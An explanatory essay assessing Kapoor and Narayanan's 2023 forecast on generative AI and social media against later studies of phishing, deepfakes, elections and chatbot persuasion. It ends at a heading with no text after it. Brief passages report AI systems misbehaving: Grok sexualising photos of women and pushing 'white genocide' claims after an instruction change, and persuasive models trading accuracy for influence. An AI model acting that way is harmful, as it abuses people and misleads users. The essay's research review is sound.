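# Kapoor and Narayanan on Generative AI and Social Media: Their 2023 Forecast and What Happened

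## What does the essay argue, and which malicious uses does it take most seriously?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Most people first encountered it in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and by the following spring people were arguing about what it would do to social media. On 16 June 2023 the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, published a long essay on the question, *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*. Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate in computer science at Princeton, wrote it with Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer science professor who had just been a visiting scientist at the Institute.

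Soon after ChatGPT came out, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus predicted "a tidal wave of misinformation" in *AI's Jurassic Park moment*. Early in 2023, someone leaked LLaMA, a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) that Meta had meant only for researchers, and many experts expected scams and propaganda to follow. The first work Kapoor and Narayanan cite is *AI Is About to Make Social Media (Much) More Toxic*, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt published in The Atlantic on 5 May 2023. In *AI Will Soon Make Social Media Much More Harmful to Liberal Democracy*, Haidt summarised its four threats: floods of garbage in public conversation; personalised "super-influencers" working for companies, criminals and foreign agents; feeds that addict children; and an advantage for authoritarian states over divided democracies.

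Kapoor and Narayanan argued that critics focused on malicious uses of AI and paid too little attention to the harm that companies and ordinary users cause with it unintentionally. They also thought hardly anyone was working out which uses might improve social media, because public-interest groups spend their effort resisting bad deployments. About half of the essay covers these two neglected subjects. In the other half, which drew more notice, they assess which malicious uses are worth worrying about.

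In the essay, synthetic media means anything produced or modified with digital technology, including a video game or a filtered holiday photo. A deepfake is the narrower category of AI-generated or AI-altered media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Disinformation is false content that someone spreads to deceive, while misinformation is false content regardless of the sharer's intent.

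### A new capability or a lower cost

People who know Photoshop have long been able to make almost anything look real. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore ask, for each malicious use, whether AI lets bad actors do something new or only lowers the cost of what they could already do. In most of the prominently discussed cases, they conclude that it only lowers the cost.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that getting a false story into people's feeds costs far more than making it up, and that generative AI does nothing to reduce the larger expense. If a hypothetical campaign spent one dollar on making content for every ninety-nine it spent on reaching people, free content would save it one per cent. Most of what the essay says about disinformation depends on this distribution bottleneck.

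Narayanan and Kapoor had raised this idea a few months earlier in *The LLaMA is out of the bag* (2023), a post from the days after the leak. There they endorsed a remark by the philosopher Seth Lazar that the cost of producing lies does not limit influence operations, and suggested that spam might work the same way. A spammer's difficulty is finding the tiny number of people who will fall for the scheme, and some spammers write deliberately unconvincing messages so that only the most gullible reply. They also proposed a test. Models slightly weaker than LLaMA had been available for years without any documented malicious use outside a research study, and if there were still no reports after the leak, people should lower their estimate of the risk. In the closing notes, however, they conceded that a language model's ability to hold a personalised conversation was probably the biggest threat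 it posed for both disinformation and fraud.

Critics questioned roughly this part of the argument. One reader, commenting on the authors' summary post, objected that personalised persuasion that can answer back is a step change, not just a cost saving. Interconnects' *Disinformation with LLMs*, a response that grew out of a conversation with Kapoor, accepted that models make content extremely cheap but treated their effect on distribution as an open question. The bottleneck argument is strongest for messages broadcast to strangers, where the sender has to win or buy scarce attention, and much weaker for a message sent to one person whose address the sender already has.

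The summary post, *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, calls the method for ranking malicious uses a "four-factor test". The essay presents it as a table with a row for each use. The fuller the row, the more harmful AI can make that use and the more it needs new defences. The reasoning in the text depends on whether AI adds a capability or cuts a cost, whether the harm requires scale and wide distribution, how badly a single case can hurt its victim, and how well existing defences work.

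### Disinformation and the Pentagon image

Kapoor and Narayanan's main example was less than a month old when the essay appeared. On the morning of 22 May 2023, a picture of black smoke beside an official-looking building spread on social media with the false claim that there had been an explosion near the Pentagon. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023), the picture first appeared on Facebook, on an account that also posted material from the QAnon conspiracy movement, and then spread to Twitter. Shortly after 10 a.m. the S&P 500 share index fell by about 0.3%, but it recovered quickly as word spread that the picture was a hoax.

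The fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon was a poor forgery. Hany Farid, an image forensics specialist at Berkeley, told the Associated Press for *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly sends jitters through stock market* (2023) that grass and concrete faded into each other and that the windows did not match photographs of the real building. He and other experts thought AI had made the image, though nobody established where it came from.

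The fake image of a Pentagon explosion spread far more because of the accounts that shared it than because of its quality. One account called itself Bloomberg Feed and had a blue check mark, but it had no connection with Bloomberg News. NPR's *Fake viral images of an explosion at the Pentagon* (2023) explained that the mark used to mean Twitter had verified the account holder's identity, but under Elon Musk's ownership it went to anyone who paid a monthly fee. The Russian state broadcaster RT posted the image to more than three million followers, and the financial site ZeroHedge posted it too. One tweet by a cryptocurrency account named WhaleChart drew over 500,000 views, according to Hurst's *How a fake image of a Pentagon explosion shared on Twitter* (2023).

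Kapoor and Narayanan argue that very little would have changed without AI. A photoshopped picture or an old photograph of a bombing would have been enough, and someone who wanted to crash the market could have paid a digital artist for ten minutes' work and got a better fake. The hoax depended on cheap access to accounts that looked trustworthy. "This story isn't about generative AI", they write, because the real problem was that Twitter had wrecked a safeguard.

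The news reports support most of this, though the essay oversimplifies the role of the blue check. It describes a hoaxer with a verified account, but the earliest known post was on Facebook, and RT would have reached its followers with or without a paid badge. Some of the price movement also came from software outside social media. Adam Kobeissi, who edits a market newsletter, told the Associated Press that trading programs scan headlines and trade on them within milliseconds. These details all concern distribution, and they don't undermine the essay's main point.

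The thought experiment shows that the hoax was possible without AI, but not that anyone would have bothered. NPR noted that fake pictures of an explosion at the White House appeared soon afterwards. When a forgery takes seconds, more people will try one on a whim, and large accounts may repeat a few of them. Kapoor and Narayanan would presumably answer that an extra thousand fakes with no audience do no damage. That is an empirical claim, and the elections of 2024 and 2026 offered a better test of it than any single hoax.

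The essay gives two more reasons for calm about disinformation. First, false political narratives are old, and Kapoor and Narayanan thought that if deepfakes did reach voters in 2024, a major cause would be the platforms' recent retreat from their own rules on misinformation. Second, they argue that people overrate how much such content affects those who see it. They cite a 2023 paper in Nature Communications by Eady and colleagues on Twitter users' exposure to accounts of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda outfit, around the 2016 US election. They say studies have detected no meaningful effect of such accounts on attitudes, polarisation or voting. This is useful evidence against the idea that a flood of posts swings an election by itself. But it covers one agency's accounts on one platform in 2016, when people still had to write the posts, and it cannot rule out effects from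 other tactics or from messages tailored more closely to each reader.

### Spear phishing

Spear phishing is fraud that uses personalised messages, such as an email that seems to come from a colleague or a bank, to extract personal information or card details. Kapoor and Narayanan grant that language models make such messages easier to write. But they object that researchers count an attack as successful once someone opens a link or an attachment, an assumption they think has not held for fifteen years. Operating systems check downloaded files, and browsers have warned of phishing pages since the mid-2000s. Many messages never arrive, because filters check the sender and other metadata, as well as the link or attachment that every attack has to carry. Varying the wording with AI would make filtering harder "only slightly (if at all)". They conclude that distribution is again the bottleneck,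 that existing defences are good, and that the sensible course is to keep strengthening them.

Later evidence has weakened this part of the essay the most, though there was little evidence at first. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), whose 25 authors include Narayanan, reframed the question as one of "marginal risk". This is how much a freely downloadable model adds to what criminals could already do with closed models or a web search. The paper reviewed seven kinds of misuse, including scams, and concluded that past studies had mostly failed to measure marginal risk.

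Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) then ran an experiment on people, reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and split them at random into four groups. The share who clicked the link was 12% for an ordinary phishing email, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails from a fully automated system, and 56% when a person checked the system's work. The fully automated system searched the web for each target, compiled a profile and wrote the message with no human help. A year earlier, comparable systems had needed human help to match the experts. A journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same click rates.

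Those percentages are rough because each group had only about 25 people. In a much larger trial, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent emails to 7,741 people at a university as part of its security training. They started with only email addresses and ran freely available models on their own machines.

| Type of email | Share who clicked |
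|---|---|
| Generic, whether a person or a model wrote it | 3.9% |
| Personalised by a language model | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 24.2% |

Personalising each email with the model cost about three US cents. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from the Berlin institute behind the work, adds that the participants knew they were in a study and had all received security training, so real victims might well click more often.

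The two experiments made different comparisons, so their results on whether AI has caught up with people may not conflict. In the first, the experts wrote a single email for their whole group, while the AI tailored every message. In the second, people tailored their messages too and beat the AI by more than two to one. Heiding and colleagues also used leading commercial models, while Czybik and colleagues used smaller ones of the kind a cautious criminal could run in private.

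The generic emails may be the most telling result for the essay's argument. A model's generic emails do no better than a person's, so all of the gain comes from looking up the target. In Kapoor and Narayanan's terms this is still a cost reduction, since a human fraudster can look up targets too, and does it better. But the saving comes at a different step than it does with disinformation. Researching each victim was the expensive part of spear phishing and the reason criminals used it sparingly, and a three-cent email removes that expense. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could raise the profits of large campaigns by up to 50 times. Kapoor and Narayanan's concession about personalisation, in the LLaMA post, was a better guide here than the essay.

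Their objection about clicks holds only in part. Neither experiment measured stolen passwords or money. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a survey experiment on workplace phishing, calls earlier findings on the persuasiveness of such emails mixed, and it records only what people say they would do with a message they know to be simulated. But checks on downloaded files do not protect someone who types a password into a false login page, and the essay itself defines the aim of spear phishing as stealing information. Czybik and colleagues cite a figure from the security firm Barracuda Networks that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails and is behind 66% of data breaches. Barracuda sells protection against such attacks, so its figure deserves some suspicion, but if it is even roughly right, many clicks end in damage.

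The evidence on email filters is mixed. When Heiding and colleagues used real spam as their control message, many email programs blocked it, often because other users had already reported the text or the links. That fits Kapoor and Narayanan's view that defences work. The researchers then toned the message down step by step until every program they tested let it through, which fits much less well with the claim that new wording hardly helps. Language models can also help defenders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, caught 97.25% of 363 phishing emails in their test and raised no false alarms, but the sample included only 18 legitimate emails, far too few to show how such a filter would behave in a busy inbox. Heiding and colleagues still judge that AI helps attackers more than defenders.

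Phishing counts do not show whether generative AI has made phishing more common. The FBI's complaint centre received about 115,000 reports of phishing in 2019 and about 300,000 in 2023, but most of that period came before ChatGPT. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, recorded 1,003,924 attacks in the first quarter of 2025. Neither count separates AI-written messages from the rest.

### Nonconsensual intimate imagery

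Nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. Kapoor and Narayanan treat it as one of the main malicious uses of generative AI and as a problem that was already widespread. In 2019, by the figures they cite, 96% of the deepfakes shared online were pornographic and more than 90% of the victims were women. By July 2020, before the image generators of 2022 appeared, a group on the messaging service Telegram had publicly shared over 100,000 sexualised deepfakes.

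Here too, AI partly makes an existing abuse easier, since anyone with Photoshop and patience could already fake a nude photograph. Video is closer to a new capability, because deepfakes that used to be prohibitively expensive can now be made on a personal laptop. That alone would not rank NCII far above disinformation, but the two also do harm differently. A false news story fails if nobody sees it, whereas a fake nude can do damage when it reaches a single employer or classmate, or when a blackmailer merely threatens to send it. The victim's distress does not depend on the number of viewers, so the difficulty of reaching a large audience limits propaganda but does not protect her.

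In 2023, platforms had rules against such images, Australia had a law, and victims could use a service that helps several platforms remove them. Kapoor and Narayanan judged these defences inadequate because removal was slow, pursuing the makers was expensive, and the threat alone did psychological harm.

Later events support that ranking. In 2024 the technology news site 404 Media observed that people who make these images mostly use the tools as intended, rather than hacking or tricking them. Early in 2026 a scandal broke over Grok, the chatbot built into X (formerly Twitter), after users had it turn ordinary photographs of women into sexualised ones. In the essay's scenario, an offender made the image on a laptop and then faced the separate problem of getting it on to a platform. With Grok, the platform's owner also supplied the tool, so an offender could make the image where the victim's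 friends and colleagues would see it.

### Voice cloning

Kapoor and Narayanan claim a new capability most clearly for voice-cloning scams, in which a fraudster imitates a relative or a boss and asks for money at once. Earlier tools were worse and harder to get, and they couldn't imitate a voice in real time. By 2023 several products could copy a voice from a one-minute recording, and as little as 30 seconds can be enough, according to a document published by the US Senate Commerce Committee.

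The essay describes three scams. An employee sent 220,000 euros abroad because he thought his boss had authorised it. The elderly parents of a 39-year-old man paid 21,000 Canadian dollars for what they thought were his legal fees. The parents of a 15-year-old girl received a demand for a million-dollar ransom but learned she was safe before they paid. Kapoor and Narayanan say that such scams, like NCII, can do harm without scale or wide distribution. A study of synthetic media and finance by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, makes a similar distinction between "broadcast" fakes for the public and "narrowcast" fakes sent to a few people through private channels. It lists voice phishing among the techniques that need priority. The essay suggests better filtering of scam calls and, above all, public education, which it calls the most robust remedy but a difficult one. Kapoor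 and Narayanan worry most about older people, because scammers already target them.

Kapoor and Narayanan partly qualify this in a footnote, where they call it debatable whether voice scams are dangerous even on a small scale, because not everyone would fall for one. A scammer who fools one family in a hundred must also call the other ninety-nine, so scale would matter. They still rank the scams high on the list because they expect them to succeed more often than spear phishing, against which defences exist, and because the calls frighten even people who never pay.

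The first of those reasons is now weaker, because it depends on phishing defences that look less dependable after the later experiments. The three cases are also weaker evidence than they seem. The euro transfer dates from 2019, well before the tools that worried Kapoor and Narayanan, and the CNN headline they cite for the ransom case says only that the mother "believes" scammers cloned her daughter's voice. A frightened parent on a bad line may mistake a stranger's sobbing for their child's with no AI involved, so this kind of fraud is hard to count, even for the police. The argument that real-time imitation is new holds up without these cases. Kapoor and Narayanan rightly leave open, in a footnote, how often criminals succeed with it.

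## Did the 2024 elections bear out the forecast on disinformation?

The 2023 essay made a fairly modest forecast about the 2024 elections. Kapoor and Narayanan were sure people would deploy "many more deepfakes". An attack advert for Ron DeSantis had already used AI images of Donald Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, the former government health adviser. Kapoor and Narayanan thought that if deepfakes succeeded, the platforms' weakened rules would be a major reason.

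Kapoor and Narayanan gave no numbers, and the second half of their forecast is conditional, so events could hardly refute it. It was still worth checking because many others expected far worse. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world, and said AI was amplifying it.

### The 78 cases

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the question in December 2024 in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reviewed every entry in WIRED magazine's database of known uses of AI to make political content in that year's elections around the world, and judged whether the person using AI in each case meant to deceive. They counted a fabricated clip of a candidate saying something she never said as deceptive, but not parody, a candidate openly using AI to translate a speech,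 or a chatbot giving a wrong answer to a voter's honest question.

They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. Four of the other 39 were financial scams that used fake videos of politicians, and without those the figure is 39 of 74. Candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, apparently to improve campaign materials in 19 of them. A few uses arguably did some good. Venezuelan journalists had AI avatars present the news so that the government could not retaliate against them, and a Californian candidate with laryngitis typed messages for a clone of his own voice to read to voters. Cases without deceptive intent can still be harmful, since they include chatbots' unintended wrong answers, which voters can act on.

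For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, by hiring a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor. The estimates never exceeded a few hundred dollars. They also found that one video in the database used a hired actor and no AI. These findings extend the essay's argument about the Pentagon hoax from one picture to a collection of cases.

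In 2024, many people were already using cheap fakes, which are misleading media made without AI. One was a recording of Kamala Harris slowed down until she seemed to slur her words. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so he appeared to predict his opponent's victory. The News Literacy Project, which logged misinformation about the US election, found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-generated content. In Bangladesh, the ratio was over twenty to one.

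The best-known deepfake of 2024 was an automated call to voters before the New Hampshire primary, in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice asked them not to vote. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the call played a fixed recording, so a human impersonator could have made it about as easily. Rules against such calls had existed for years, and the Federal Communications Commission fined the perpetrator $6 million. The call could work only on people who believed the president was personally asking them not to vote, and it is unclear how many did.

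Those points are fair, but the robocall case fits the essay's theory of distribution poorly. A robocaller needs no followers or blue check, because the telephone network delivers the message to anyone with a phone number, and the obstacle was the law. Software also differs from a human impersonator in more than cost, since a person might refuse the job or later give evidence about who ordered it.

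### From distribution to demand

In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan explained the weakness of AI disinformation mainly by the distribution bottleneck. In 2024 they still mentioned the bottleneck, but relied mainly on the demand for misinformation. People look for information that suits what they already believe, and they are less sceptical when they find it. A successful falsehood therefore mostly reaches people who agree with its message, while those on the other side will reject it however well made it is. Additional misinformation competes for the same attention, and a small group of partisans who already consume a lot of misinformation will consume most of it.

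The two explanations are compatible, but they predict different things. An easy new way to reach people would make AI fakes much more dangerous if distribution is the limit, but would change little if demand is. Demand also explains, as distribution cannot, why crude fakes do so well, since people who like the message don't look closely for signs of fakery. But the demand explanation is harder to test. Unless someone has measured demand beforehand, a fake's failure can always be attributed to low demand and its success to high demand. The demand explanation also somewhat weakens the 2023 warning about platforms, since weaker rules matter less if people will seek out falsehoods anyway.

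Kapoor and Narayanan think the claim applies best to close, polarised races in which the main parties can reach voters about equally well, so voters already have all the misinformation they want.

### How much the count can prove

A database of reported cases omits any that nobody noticed or reported. Messages in private groups are easy to miss, and so is AI-written text, because it looks like any other text. Kapoor and Narayanan were surprised by how few entries there were and acknowledged that many might be missing. They note that the German Marshall Fund's list had only 133 entries, although it began in September 2023. The similar size of the two lists is somewhat reassuring, but both could miss the same cases.

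The study also gives each case equal weight, whether ten people saw it or ten million. The cost of making similar content without AI doesn't measure its effect, because a fake that costs $200 to make by hand might still change votes. The cost estimate also covers only single items. Spending a few hundred dollars on each item would become expensive for someone making a thousand variations of a video, which is where one would expect AI to make the most difference.

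Kapoor and Narayanan were assessing their own forecast, and they made both the judgements of intent and the cost estimates. An earlier version of the introduction said that most AI use was not deceptive, but they publicly corrected "most" to "half".

Media researchers Simon and Altay (2025) provide an outside check in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. They collected evidence from many countries and found that AI accounted for a small part of the misinformation that people had managed to count.

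| Where | What was counted | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Election misinformation logged by the News Literacy Project | about 6% |
| Bangladesh | Items checked by professional fact-checkers | 1.9% |
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | about 1% |
| Meta's platforms, worldwide | Fact-checked election misinformation | under 1% |

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute confirmed just 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election. Some of these figures deserve caution, since Meta was reporting on itself and fact-checkers choose what to check. Still, organisations with different methods and interests all reported low figures.

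Simon and Altay are not fully independent judges. The Knight Institute also published their review, they cite the 78-case study, and they had argued in 2023 that fears of AI misinformation were overblown. Their conclusion is still careful, since they think the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtler ones.

Slovakia is the hardest case for Kapoor and Narayanan's forecast. Two days before its 2023 parliamentary election, a fake audio clip that seemed to catch the pro-European candidate in electoral fraud went viral, and the pro-Russian candidate won. Simon and Altay attribute both the clip's success and the election result to distrust of institutions and existing pro-Russian feeling. Their explanation is plausible, and it again rests on demand for disinformation. But nobody knows how many votes the clip changed, and in a close race a few would matter.

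One much higher estimate seems to contradict this. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, studied posts about the US election from July to September 2024 and estimated that AI had generated about 12% of the images and 1.4% of the texts. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether each image was AI-generated, a method that scored 0.96 out of 1 on a test set in which half the images were AI-generated. Because most images on X are not AI-generated, even a low rate of false alarms inflates the total. If GPT-4o made errors 4% of the time in each direction, the true share of AI images would be nearer 9%.

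Even 9% is a lot of images, but the researchers measured where the images came from, not whether they deceived anyone. A cartoonish picture of a candidate riding a lion counts the same as a forged photograph. AI images can be common in political talk while AI deception stays rare, roughly as one would expect if half of all known uses are not deceptive.

Of the 128 accounts whose AI images were reposted most, 82.8% paid for X Premium, which provides a blue check and priority in replies and searches. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's complaint about paid blue checks, but it doesn't show that the subscription caused the reach, since people who post a lot have more reason to pay.

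### What the people making propaganda said

Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) challenge Kapoor and Narayanan more directly in *Generative Propaganda*. They interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around those countries' 2024 elections. In Taiwan they spoke to fact-checkers, officials and others who counter propaganda, and in India they also spoke to people who make political content. They accept that deceptive deepfakes were rare, but they reject Kapoor and Narayanan's reasons. They think fear of the law, concern for reputation and social context explain the rarity much better than cost, distribution and saturated demand do.

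The interviews offer some evidence for this. Taiwan had made spreading deepfakes of candidates a crime punishable by prison. In India, the founder of an AI company began putting visible watermarks on his work after a deepfake of an actress caused a national outcry. The owner of a popular Instagram page said that he would lose his marketing work if he were caught doing something shady. Social context also made fakes less believable. When a video showed a US politician endorsing a Taiwanese party, the head of a fact-checking centre knew it was false because every major newspaper would have reported a real endorsement.

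Many Indian creators did not want to deceive anyone. One consultant made an AI image of a candidate cartoonish because viewers who liked the message did not care whether the picture was real. This supports the demand explanation more than Daepp and colleagues allow.

They say that well-funded campaigns get around the distribution bottleneck by hiring influencers, paying content farms for posts and messaging voters directly on encrypted apps. Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that hiring influencers is the expense they had in mind. But then the bottleneck protects voters only from people without money, and not from states and political parties, which can afford these methods.

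Their account of what AI does contribute is harder to rebut. AI can vary the wording of posts, which helps with distribution because platforms and fact-checkers look for repeated sentences to spot paid campaigns and cut off their reach. It also translates, so a small team can work in languages it doesn't speak, and it helps tailor material to narrow groups, such as a particular caste or occupation. The use for translation was less of a surprise, since Kapoor and Narayanan had allowed in 2023 that AI might make propagandists more culturally fluent abroad, though they drew no conclusions from this.

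Interviews have weaknesses as evidence about motives. The people who agreed to talk had reputations to protect, and many let the researchers use their names. No propagandists in Taiwan took part, nor did anonymous troll groups. Daepp and colleagues acknowledge that legal and reputational fears hardly affect anonymous or foreign operators. Something else must explain why those groups produced so few deepfakes in 2024, and the older explanations could still apply.

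### Conversation and coordinated accounts

Almost all the evidence from 2024 concerns images, recordings and posts. In December 2025, two large studies tested chatbots that respond to users' arguments.

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Science, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had tens of thousands of British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with statements on the issue before and after. Talking to GPT-4o moved opinion about 3 points (41%) further on a 100-point scale than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. Models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with facts and evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

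According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans in the companion study in Nature chatted with a model that argued for either Harris or Trump before the 2024 election. The model raised support for the candidate it argued for by around 2 to 3 points out of 100, with a larger effect on people who initially opposed that candidate.

This is a problem for the demand explanation, which says that people on the other side are extremely hard to convince. Kapoor and Narayanan made that claim about false information, and most of what the chatbots told people was true. But enough of it was false to make that distinction less clear, and in both studies the models moved people towards views they had not sought out.

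There are good reasons to discount the size of these effects. The participants were paid. Going by the British figures, even the 200-word message shifted opinion by about 7 points, but Simon and Altay report that field experiments on real campaigning in US general elections find an average effect of zero on whom people vote for. Outside the laboratory, there is also the distribution problem of getting voters to argue with a chatbot, which they did for nine minutes on average in the British study. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point in that study, whereas all the gain in the phishing experiments came from personal details. This small effect casts some doubt on the value of propaganda aimed at narrow groups.

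A company that trains a popular chatbot, however, doesn't have the distribution problem. People now go to chatbots for all kinds of advice, so the company doesn't need to find voters or pay to reach them. Kapoor and Narayanan don't consider their early concession about personalised conversation when they reason about elections, though the experiments suggest they should.

Some researchers also warn that AI could run accounts as well as write their posts. One operator might direct many accounts that pass for unrelated people, respond to real users and support one another. This would reduce the labour of building an audience, which Kapoor and Narayanan said AI had not changed. The evidence for such networks is thin so far. Chen and colleagues found that the top spreaders of AI content on X behaved more like automated accounts than other users did, and suggested that they might be coordinated,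 but did not establish it. In India, operators were still paying people to post, because labour there is cheap, and used AI only to vary the text. Fake accounts also have to attract real readers before they can persuade anyone. But Kapoor and Narayanan were describing how hard it was to get attention in 2023, and that could change.

### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

By the US midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns were openly using AI-made content. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports the spending total from a count by the journalism institute Poynter. It was more than 3,000 times the total for the 2024 cycle, so the 2024 total was no more than about $62,000. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the 2026 ads.

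Much of the spending on AI-generated political ads came late. Franz and Ridout (2026) reported the total in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* in early October. Ten days later, Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, reported 220 ads in a tally by the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising. The average was roughly $620,000 an ad. Campaigns were still paying heavily to get their ads seen, whatever AI saved them on production, much as the bottleneck argument would suggest.

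The ads do not seem to have achieved much. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) reported for NPR that Republicans had suffered heavy losses in races at every level. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his Senate race in Texas. His win shows that a candidate can be deepfaked often and still win. But these results are weak evidence about the ads' effect, because a party can lose for many reasons and nobody can say how Talarico would have done without the deepfakes.

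Paid advertising also tests something different from covert disinformation. An advertiser can pay to get past the bottleneck of reaching an audience. It usually operates under its own name, with legal advice and a reputation to protect, which are the restraints that Daepp and colleagues found at work in India, and it can succeed without deceiving anyone. A covert operator has to hide its identity and win attention without openly paying for it. The poor return on $187 million therefore supports the view that voters are hard to move even when somebody has paid to reach them, but it is weak evidence about hidden networks, because their work would not appear in a tally of advertising.

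Campaigns are unlikely to stop using AI in ads. Republican strategists told Javaid that they were still learning how to use it and had a lot left to try. Two days later, NPR added in a radio report, *Postmortem of AI ads* (Javaid, 2026), that the data AI companies had gathered during the campaign would help target future ads to very specific audiences.

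## What did the authors expect from uses that are not malicious?

The rest of the essay covers nonmalicious uses, which Kapoor and Narayanan thought critics were neglecting. The people and companies behind these uses don't mean to hurt anyone, but they may still do so. Although Kapoor and Narayanan don't spell it out, the distribution bottleneck is another reason to take these uses seriously, because a platform that puts AI into its own feed already has the audience.

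### Four kinds of synthetic media

Filters on TikTok and Instagram alter people's own pictures. Kapoor and Narayanan write that even simple filters had made users compare themselves unfavourably with their peers and feel worse about their bodies, and that realistic AI filters such as Bold Glamour could make both effects worse. A ban on such filters would be hard to write because there is no obvious line between a brightened photo and a generated one.

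Companies trained most image generators on artists' pictures without permission, and artists feared losing commissions for logos and branding. Adobe trained its Firefly model on licensed and public-domain images. That addresses the lack of consent, but illustrators can still lose work to a model trained this way.

AI-generated illustrations can cause problems even when the motive is good. Amnesty International used them to depict police brutality during Colombia's 2021 protests, arguing that real photographs could expose protesters to reprisals. Critics objected that a human rights group shouldn't risk appearing to fabricate evidence, and Amnesty withdrew the images.

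Kapoor and Narayanan thought most AI entertainment was harmless and "at worst vapid", except for videos that used murder victims as entertainment. Some synthetic videos already had tens of millions of views, and one popular TikTok channel posted videos of invented car crashes. TikTok's algorithm selects clips by how people respond to them, so it hardly matters who made a clip or whether anyone would follow its maker. Kapoor and Narayanan expected platforms to recommend more of whatever held people's attention, however mindless.

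### Chatbots that might improve social media

Kapoor and Narayanan also wanted researchers to study "pro-social" chatbots, which platforms would add to help people inform and understand one another. They weren't sure language models were reliable enough for this.

One proposal was counterspeech, or answering a false or hateful post instead of removing it. Twitter's Community Notes already worked this way. Volunteers write corrections, and a note appears under a post once raters with differing views agree that it helps. Few misleading posts received a note, probably because few people were writing notes, so Kapoor and Narayanan suggested that software could find doubtful posts and draft notes for people to vote on.

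X began a trial of almost exactly this in July 2025. Developers can connect AI programs that write notes, while human raters still decide which notes appear. The risks described in the essay apply here too. A model can invent facts, and raters may approve notes containing them because people tend to trust automated answers. Kapoor and Narayanan also warned that authoritarian governments could use automated counterspeech to silence dissent.

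Kapoor and Narayanan also thought a chatbot could answer factual questions. If two people were arguing about the energy costs of electric and petrol cars, it could find and summarise the research, though it would have to choose trustworthy sources and combine them without making things up. This prediction came true on X, where users now tag Grok under a post to ask whether the post is true. They did not list the danger that whoever controls a chatbot's instructions can change its answers to everyone at once, whereas a Community Note needs agreement between people with different views. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and its maker, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions.

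Platforms often remove posts with little explanation. Kapoor and Narayanan also suggested that a chatbot could tell users which rule a post breaks before they publish it, then help them rewrite it. But if the chatbot also made the decisions, users might talk it into approving posts that break the rules. Writing assistants, which LinkedIn was already adding in 2023, help people who aren't fluent in a language, but they also make it easy to produce spam. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish spam from disinformation because spammers aim to make money from clicks.

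### The gun-control experiment

The last kind of chatbot would mediate in arguments, and Kapoor and Narayanan could point to an experiment. For *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues had 1,574 people discuss gun laws online in October 2022, each with someone who disagreed. In a randomly chosen set of conversations, one partner got help from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. On every other turn, the system intercepted that person's message and offered three rewrites. One restated the other side's point, one acknowledged that a different view was legitimate, and one was more polite. The writer could send a rewrite, edit it or keep the original, and writers accepted about two-thirds of the 2,742 suggestions.

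People whose partner received at least one suggestion from the assistant benefited most. They rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in unassisted chats did. They also scored 2.5 points higher on a measure of willingness to respect political opponents, and about 6 points higher in chats long enough for four suggestions. The partners who received the suggestions did not enjoy the conversation more, but they also became more respectful of opponents. The assistant changed views on guns no more than an ordinary chat did, which reassured Argyle and colleagues because they wanted to promote respect rather than agreement.

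These effects are modest, and the researchers found no sign of them when they followed up nearly three months later. Only 44% of participants were in chats that ran to full length, so the 6-point figure depends on the conversations that lasted. The participants were also anonymous strangers talking in pairs, with no followers watching and rewarding cutting replies as they do on social media. Kapoor and Narayanan asked for trials on real platforms for this sort of reason. They also wondered who would decide which conversations need softening, and whether polite wording would just cover up deep political divisions. Readers may also value courtesy less once they suspect that software wrote it.

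### Feeds that the platform generates

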